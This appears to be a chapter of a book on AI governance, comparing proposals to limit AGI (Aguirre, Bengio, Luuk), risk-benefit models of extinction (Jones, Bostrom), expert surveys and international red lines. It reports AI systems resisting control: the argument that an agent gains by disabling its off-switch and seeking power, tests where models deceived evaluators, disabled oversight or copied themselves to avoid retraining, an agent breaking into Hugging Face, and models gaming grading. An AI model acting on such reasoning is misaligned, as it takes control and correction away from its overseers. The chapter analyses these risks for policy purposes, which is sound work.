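Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to set limits on AGI that the market will not. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in systems that are high in all three. People combine these properties, which is why they are so effective and why a system that did the same could replace them altogether.

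To apply the test, an assessor rates a system on autonomy, generality and intelligence, then counts the high ratings. Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction or oversight. Generality is the range of tasks it can do and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is its competence at those tasks. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one high rating, such as a bot that bids in auctions. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and managing them will take major effort. Nobody should build a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts.

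DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than any human, but it does nothing else, and it runs only when a researcher enters a sequence. It easily stays within Aguirre's limit. Someone could still use its predictions to design a toxin. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

A chatbot built on a current frontier model scores high on generality and, in many subjects, on intelligence. It answers and then waits, and only this low autonomy keeps it within the limit. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to change. A customer can raise it in an afternoon, without changing the model's weights, by giving the model a goal and connecting it to a harness, the software that lets it act over many steps.

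Coding agents are the hardest case. In 2025 Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as tools, along with agents that were "competent but narrow and controllable". That description fits software that suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept. An agent that works for hours, runs its own programs and searches the web has high autonomy, and at many programming tasks its intelligence is high too. Its generality is harder to judge. Its assigned task may be narrow, but the programs it writes can move money, send messages or attack a server, and the model underneath has usually learned far more than programming. An assessor who rated generality by the assigned task would have called the agent that broke into Hugging Face narrow, because its benchmark covered only cybersecurity. An assessor who considered what the agent could do with its tools would have placed it much closer to the forbidden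 combination.

Aguirre's test identifies what to look for but gives no cut-off for "high", and he describes his categories as points on continuous spectra. As with tests for AGI, a regulator would have to rate the whole system, including its harness, and rate it again whenever people add tools. Nobody can do that reliably for a model whose weights are public, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify.

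Aguirre asks for a guarantee when a system does have some autonomy. The chapter *Engineering the future* defines a guarantee as the probability that something will happen, plus a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Aguirre hopes researchers can write mathematical proofs that AI systems have properties such as "a human can shut this system down". They can already do this for short programs and simple properties. A harness might be short enough, but it is much harder to prove anything about a neural network with a trillion weights, and Aguirre calls the programme very ambitious.

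Aguirre believes people would lose surprisingly little if AI development stopped at tools. Many of the most capable systems in science are narrow, and he would rather give existing physicists and biologists powerful tools than replace them. The mathematical results of November 2026 partly support his view, since people still directed the work. But he admits that cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

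### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, has proposed limiting the autonomy of the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

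P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a 70% probability of being right and implies a 1% chance of liver damage, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 40% chance. The system weights each theory's estimate by the theory's probability, so the more dangerous theory affects the result even though it is probably wrong. The system outputs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would output 1%.

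Bengio also wants to keep AI from imitating human goals, such as staying alive, as chatbots may do when they learn to imitate people from human text. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "I don't want to die" as evidence about the person who wrote it and look for an explanation, rather than learn to produce such sentences as its own.

Researchers could use the Scientist AI to form hypotheses, and companies could use it to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. The second use is meant for a world in which companies keep building agents.

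A Scientist AI could become an agent in several ways. Most simply, anyone with a copy of the model could write a program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and carries out the answer, restoring the step Karnofsky wanted to leave out. A subtler risk comes from rewarding accurate forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, so the system could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and his colleagues would prevent this by keeping real-world effects out of the training objective and by asking for predictions on the assumption that nobody will hear them. A good scientist also chooses what to measure next, which Gwern would count as a kind of agency. Having people approve and run the experiments keeps the system a tool, but brings back the delay that drives companies towards agents.

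### Why a capable agent might resist control

Fear of agents rests largely on an argument about instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it reach some other goal. Suppose an agent estimates a probability q that its operators will switch it off before it finishes its task. If it would otherwise succeed with probability p, its chance of success is (1 − q) × p. Disabling the switch raises that to p, provided the attempt carries no risk of its own. An agent that pursues only its task therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators. The same reasoning favours acquiring money and computing power, because they help with nearly any task.

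*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument that staying switched on is the better choice for an agent under most goals. In a simple case, switching off leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves three others open. If someone picks the agent's goal at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the best, staying on is better for three out of four goals. The share rises if staying on leaves more outcomes open.

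Aguirre compares such an agent to a corporation, which exists to make a profit but also seeks political influence and keeps secrets because both help it make one. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he cites tests in which existing models deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves to avoid retraining. Researchers generally designed those tests to tempt the model, so the results are better evidence that the behaviour is possible than that it is common.

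Critics reject several premises of this argument. Karnofsky objected that Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, which people often cited to him as proof that an AGI would have such drives, simply defined AI as a system with goals. Self-protection would serve no purpose in a program without lasting goals. This objection was strong in 2012, but it applies to less of the field now that companies sell systems designed to pursue goals.

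Another premise is that the agent's goal leaves no room for correction. Turner's calculation draws goals at random, whereas developers can train for deference. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Stuart Russell and colleagues, showed that an agent unsure of what its user wants has a reason to accept being switched off, because the user's attempt to do so is a sign that the agent is about to make a mistake. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain of what the user wants. Developers also cannot reliably tell whether a trained network has this uncertainty or has only learned to behave as if it did.

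Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the idea of AGI rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines will develop goals and a drive to preserve themselves as people do, and that superior calculation would make a machine all-powerful. He thinks governments should regulate particular applications of AI.

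Mueller's objection to unlimited generality is a fair response to some of the more extravagant claims about superintelligence, but an agent could do great damage with only the abilities of an ordinary team of professionals. He treats misbehaviour as a flaw in how people specified the task. OpenAI found an example in 2016, when a program it had trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A designer who notices that points were the wrong reward can change it. This works as long as people see the flaw in time and the system cannot stop them from repairing it. The charge of treating machines like people also misses the argument about instrumental goals, which doesn't assume that machines have human feelings. A chess program, for example, defends its king because it would otherwise lose the game.

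Mueller's most persuasive point is that an AI needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and intelligence alone does not supply these. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how the system would get and keep them. The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent can take over other people's computers without any physical help, but controlling a few servers is far less than controlling a power grid.

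Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions of this kind in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that many authors compare machines with people as if the two were rivals, and that a considerable number tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without showing how a machine would acquire these traits. Estimates of probabilities and dates are very common. Almost none of the papers deal with the material conditions for advanced AI, such as chips, investment and ownership of infrastructure. Bareis and colleagues' checklist for readers includes whether an author switches from AI to AGI partway through, and whether the author or the author's employer benefits from attention to AI.

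The checklist would catch some weak arguments for early limits. But Bareis and colleagues also call the futures described in these papers "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories. Their method cannot establish this, because a danger can be real even if many authors argue for it badly. Consciousness, the assumption they criticise most, plays no part in the argument about instrumental goals, and Aguirre says that sentience is not required. They also searched only two databases, in September 2024, and acknowledge that critical authors seem to publish elsewhere. Much technical work on AI safety may also be missing from those databases, since it often appears at conferences or online.

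People could also lose control without the machine resisting them. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive keeps getting good advice from AI, understands less and less of how the system produced it, and ends up only clicking "yes, go ahead". Each step is voluntary, but an executive who reversed course alone would lose to competitors. The critics' objections about goals and self-preservation don't apply to this scenario. It could happen even with tool AI, since a tool whose every recommendation gets approved has much the same effect as an agent.

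### Limiting control and knowledge instead of intelligence

If the danger depends on what a system is able to do in the world, governments could concentrate on that and leave intelligence alone. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes this case. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, splits an agent's real-world competence into three parts:

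Competence = IKC + KC + C

I stands for intelligence, K for the agent's relevant knowledge, and C for control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers discovering something new and using it. The second covers following known recipes, and the third covers simply using authority, as when a mediocre dictator ruins a country. Control appears in every term, so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is.

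Taken literally, the formula gives an agent with I = 0.5, K = 0.2 and C = 0.1 a competence of 0.13. Doubling its intelligence raises that only to 0.14, while doubling its control raises it to 0.26. But this follows from how Luuk built the formula. He offers it as a simple scheme that satisfies his assumptions, and did not derive it from measurements of real systems.

Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, of which only a share r are productive. The agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If r is 0.1, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive hypothesis 91% of the time and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the superintelligent agent progresses almost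 five times faster. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1).

Tests take time however clever the agent is. Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, and even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He then required authorisation for ten of the steps. In the digital setting, this cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on dead ends, so waiting for approval slowed it proportionally less. This is another case of Amdahl's law. Luuk wants to preserve the human delay that Gwern considers the fatal weakness of tool AI.

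The simulations are less reassuring about superintelligence than they look. The ceiling of nine comes from Luuk's chosen values of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model doesn't show how far a superintelligence would outperform a person. The model also assumes that every agent spends the same time on a given test, whereas an able scientist designs experiments that settle several questions at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out competitive races and the reuse of earlier discoveries.

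Luuk's argument is strongest where progress depends on laboratories, clinical trials or factories. He concedes that it is weaker in purely digital settings, where an agent can run thousands of trials quickly and immediately use any access it gains. The Hugging Face attack took place in such a setting. Luuk would respond by putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or two people's approval before any human or machine can change a critical system. He accepts that such controls are ultimately futile, leaving only alignment, if every complex system contains a flaw that a superintelligence would eventually find. He thinks whether a system contains such a flaw depends on how well people design it.

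Luuk's reasons for not limiting intelligence are less convincing. Lower intelligence substantially delayed progress in all his scenarios. He still opposes limiting it because, if AI improves very fast, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge will have time to work. But a limit set before training, such as the caps on computing power that Aguirre proposes, would not depend on an operator acting in time. Luuk's better argument is that developers will resist such limits because less intelligent models are less useful.

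Limits on control also cost money, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode them. He advises developers to keep models in "advisory" mode by default and to require explicit approval, rate limits and logs for anything more. Karnofsky proposed something similar in 2012, but Luuk adds restrictions on access to the banks, laboratories and power stations that an agent might try to use. A bank that makes its agents wait for two signatures will be slower than one that doesn't, so it is unlikely to keep the rule for long unless its competitors have to follow it too.

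## Weighing the benefits of AGI against the risk of extinction

Limits that keep people in charge of AI also delay any benefits from AGI. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much AGI would improve life if it went well, and whose lives count. Economists and philosophers have estimated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting, and their answers range from almost none to 97%. They differ mostly in their assumptions about what is valuable, not about AI.

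### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. For each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity dies out with probability δ. Society should continue until

v(c) = g/δ

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a probability δ of extinction, so it is worthwhile only while δ × v(c) is less than g. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6.

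He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. He tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, figures he calls "completely made up". At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. People value their lives more as they get richer, but how fast v rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to welfare.

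If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ.

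The acceptable risk falls so sharply because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, Jones's figures make welfare equal to 7 − 1/c, where c = 1 is average American consumption today and death counts as 0. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise an average American's welfare only from 6 to 7, and few people would risk losing 6 to gain 1 unless the odds were very good.

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, both for fast growth and for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once:

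| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Raising utility from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the figure. Longer lives would justify much more risk, because in this model extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to between 26% and 31% for γ of 2 or 3.

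For anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medicine rather than economic growth. Medicine is the benefit with the least evidence so far, given that Isomorphic Labs had not begun human trials in October 2026. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower all the figures in the table.

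### Counting future people or only those alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions in two papers because he counts different people in each. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts the people who could live if humanity settled other stars. At ten billion per star, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

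Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so on this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

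Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligent medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

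Bostrom wrote in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, so his 2026 calculation isn't simply a change of mind. He does not present the calculation as a complete ethical view, and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender points out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live millennia from now, or even to foreigners alive today. That is a fair description of how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right.

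The 97% limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. If they reduce the risk by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of zero for a starting risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and more than nine years for 50%.

Some of these delays are probably too short. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. His rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but overstates how many people die during a short wait. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best delay for a starting risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The correct figure is somewhat lower, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but is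 still likely to be years.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. This plan assumes that the danger begins at deployment, but OpenAI was still testing its agent when the agent broke into Hugging Face. A more capable system might not stay in the laboratory throughout the pause.

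### A break-even calculation for one year's delay

A simple illustration shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose a developer could launch AGI today with a probability p of killing everyone, and that success would save everyone then alive from dying. Let m be the share of people who die in an ordinary year, and p′ the risk if the developer waits a year. Launching now saves a share 1 − p of today's population on average, while waiting saves (1 − m)(1 − p′). Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting is better if

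p − p′ > m(1 − p)/(1 − m)

With p = 10% and m = 0.75%, the right-hand side is 0.0075 × 0.9/0.9925, or about 0.7 percentage points. A year's delay therefore saves lives only if safety work in that year brings the risk below about 9.3%. Removing a tenth of the risk would be enough, because it would lower the risk to 9%, but removing only a twentieth would leave it at 9.5%, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

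A much smaller reduction in risk would justify a year's delay if AGI would do less for people's health. If successful AGI prevented only one in ten of the deaths that would otherwise occur during the year, few people would lose anything by waiting, and the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points. The required reduction is also smaller if future people count. If 100 future lives for each person alive today depend on avoiding catastrophe, and a year's wait harms none of them, a cut of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough.

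A delay can also increase the risk, and it would then fail on all of these counts. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A pause might move development to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that developers make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends. Anyone who wants to delay AGI therefore has to explain what people would do with the time and why rivals would not use it to overtake them.

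### What experts think the risk is

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in major AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

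Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When a public event at Harvard University put a similar question to its audience, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event began. People who choose to attend a discussion of AI and extinction are likely to be more worried than most. Language models give more uniform answers. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the replies of 241 models to the AI Impacts question, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from human writing, some of it presumably about these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

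*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. In late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds, in which they read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and copying themselves. With practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%.

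None of these percentages can be used in Jones's equation, which requires the probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, and humanity would easily survive the financial losses. For extinction, they cite a forecasting tournament that put the risk from AI this century at roughly 3%. Their comparison of the world with and without safeguards is still useful, because it comes closest of these surveys to measuring how much risk people can remove.

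*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from mid-2024, which 4,260 researchers answered, fewer than one in ten of those invited. The survey asked what one thing worried them most about AI, but did not ask for probabilities. About 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 4% alignment and control, and only 3% existential risk. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already.

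All of these researchers answered before the agents of 2026 appeared. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He gave no percentage for the risk, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but he knows these training methods unusually well. The three-year period he described ends at about the time Hassabis expects AGI.

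### Guesses, consent and tiny probabilities

Like Müller and Spielkamp, O'Donovan and colleagues distrust probabilities from expert polls because they think these numbers hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is a good reason to doubt precise figures, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow the launch, and it will act on an unstated guess.

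Under the break-even formula, whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the guessed risk of extinction. At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, a year's delay has to remove about a seventh of the risk to be worthwhile. At their mean of 16.2%, it has to remove only about a twenty-fifth. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, expects AGI to save everyone and counts only living people should accept a year's delay only if it removes three-quarters of the risk. Together, these beliefs make a strong case against waiting, but giving up any one of them weakens it considerably.

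The lack of consent is a more basic problem. A patient who agrees to risky surgery risks one life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks eight billion and has asked hardly any of those people. If asked, they would disagree with one another. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones finds that people with little to spend have more reason to take the risk. But personal circumstances don't fully determine people's views. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and might die in an AI catastrophe before he is 65, and he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present conditions.

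A rule requiring everyone's consent would prevent anyone from launching AGI, but it would also prevent a government from delaying it, because some people with terminal cancer would refuse to wait. Consent is therefore a poor test of how much risk to accept, though it is more useful for deciding who should choose. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. A company that launches early keeps much of the profit if things go well and shares the loss with everyone if they don't, so it has reason to accept more risk than the public would. Voters can remove a government that misjudges the risk, at least while there is still time to correct the mistake, but they have no such power over a company. Even an elected government, however, would be risking the lives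 of people in other countries.

The problem of tiny probabilities mainly affects arguments that count future people. If 10²³ future lives are at stake, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion saves 100 billion of them on average, so it would take priority over saving everyone alive today. Philosophers call this "fanaticism", and many see it as a sign that something is wrong with the method. The same method can also be used to argue against a ban on AGI. If humanity needs AGI to reach other stars, even a tiny chance that a ban would become permanent means losing a comparable number of lives on average.

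Jones's model shows a milder version of this instability. With γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%. This happens because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. A legislator should not base a law on a calculation this sensitive to assumptions about birth rates.

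This objection does much less damage to the case for protecting people alive today, since a risk of 5% or 10% is not tiny.

### Who has to prove what

With probabilities this uncertain, much depends on which side bears the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses the precautionary principle to place it on people who want to build AGI, who would have to show that its risks are manageable. Klotz does not think this amounts to a prohibition.

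David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart supports his view with an evolutionary argument. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented several ways to wipe themselves out, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He suggests that general intelligence may itself be dangerous to whoever has it, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results. If so, even a perfectly aligned AGI would be a threat.

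The evolutionary evidence is thin. Humans are the only species with this kind of intelligence, and they haven't died out. Horseshoe crabs are a selective comparison, since most species without general intelligence have gone extinct. Klotz acknowledges that intelligence has value beyond survival. Even without the evolutionary argument, his conclusion about the burden of proof can rest on the lack of consent and the fact that nobody could undo a catastrophic launch.

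Sunstein's objection to strict precaution applies here too, because delaying AGI may also lead to deaths. Drug regulators have faced the same problem. They make a company prove that its product is safe and effective, although some patients die during the trials. They can defend this requirement because a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers and produces evidence within a few years. A developer cannot test a superintelligence on a few volunteers in the same way, and nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within the 0.7 percentage points that the break-even calculation requires. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to specify what other evidence they can offer.

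## Writing red lines that can be tested

A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI whatever its benefits, so a legislature that draws one no longer has to weigh possible cures against the risk of extinction case by case. But the legislature still has to describe the prohibited act clearly enough for a developer, an inspector and a judge to agree on whether it has occurred, and few of the red lines proposed so far are that clear.

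### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

Some red lines restrict what people may do with AI. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their conduct, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model capable of either task remains legal under these limits, which a person or government breaks only by using it in the forbidden way.

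Other red lines restrict what an AI system itself may do, so the developer has to build a system that never crosses them, even when a user asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives impersonation as an example of both kinds. A fraudster who has a model imitate somebody's voice breaks a limit on use, while a limit on behaviour forbids the system from ever claiming to be human and makes the developer responsible if it does.

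Limits on behaviour are the only kind that can address loss of control, since nobody told the agent that attacked Hugging Face to do so. They also rule out some legitimate uses. One of the post's examples forbids an agent from ever monitoring a public street for security purposes, which would stop a shopkeeper from using one to watch for burglars.

It is hard to prove that a system will never do something. Suppose it crosses a red line with probability p each time it runs. The chance of seeing no violation in n test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that p is below one in 10,000. A product that runs a million times a day could still cross the line up to 100 times daily. This calculation also assumes that users behave like the testers, but some users deliberately search for prompts that get round a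 model's safeguards.

The OECD post would still require developers to prove compliance in advance, though it concedes that for many current language models "probably they cannot". It compares developers to nuclear plant operators, who must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that safe. Applied strictly, this requirement would turn many behavioural red lines into a ban on frontier models as developers now build them. A legislature that doesn't want such a ban has to state the failure rate it would accept, which is awkward in a rule meant to have no exceptions.

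The post recommends defining a red line by describing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. "Power-seeking" is difficult to define this way. An agent that requests more computing power to finish its task faster is gaining power in some sense, but so is any program that asks for more memory. Self-replication is easier to define, because copying a model's weights to another computer is an identifiable event.

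### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

In March 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing proposed five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
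- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs immediately, and to give countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with test results, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

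Three of the five lines forbid an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. As written, the line on cyberattacks may already forbid GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI rated its cybersecurity abilities "critical". If the line covered only attacks that happen, it would not even have applied to the agent that broke into Hugging Face, because the economic damage was minimal. A court would need to know which reading the drafters intended, and how large a loss is "serious".

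The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society (2025), two non-profits that manage the campaign.

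Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that more than 200 people signed the *Global Call* at its launch, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign now lists more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Such a broad group could sign partly because the *Global Call* endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

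The campaign would limit uses of AI such as lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and manipulation of large populations, and behaviours such as self-replication and operating in ways that nobody can shut down. It expects a treaty to set common rules, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

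The organisers also held six workshops in five countries, with officials, company researchers and civil society groups. They report that the same six areas came up independently in each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, since people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably already read the usual lists. Agreeing on a subject is also much easier than agreeing on a rule. Nearly everyone opposes AI that helps build biological weapons, but they may disagree about whether explaining how viruses mutate counts as helping.

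By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the campaign wanted. All 193 UN member states had been invited to discuss AI governance in Geneva in July, at the first session of a new Global Dialogue (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)). About four months before the deadline, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and for independent verification instead of self-reporting (The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026)).

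On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among them. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such meetings would fall well short of a prohibition, and the statement names no act that anyone must refrain from.

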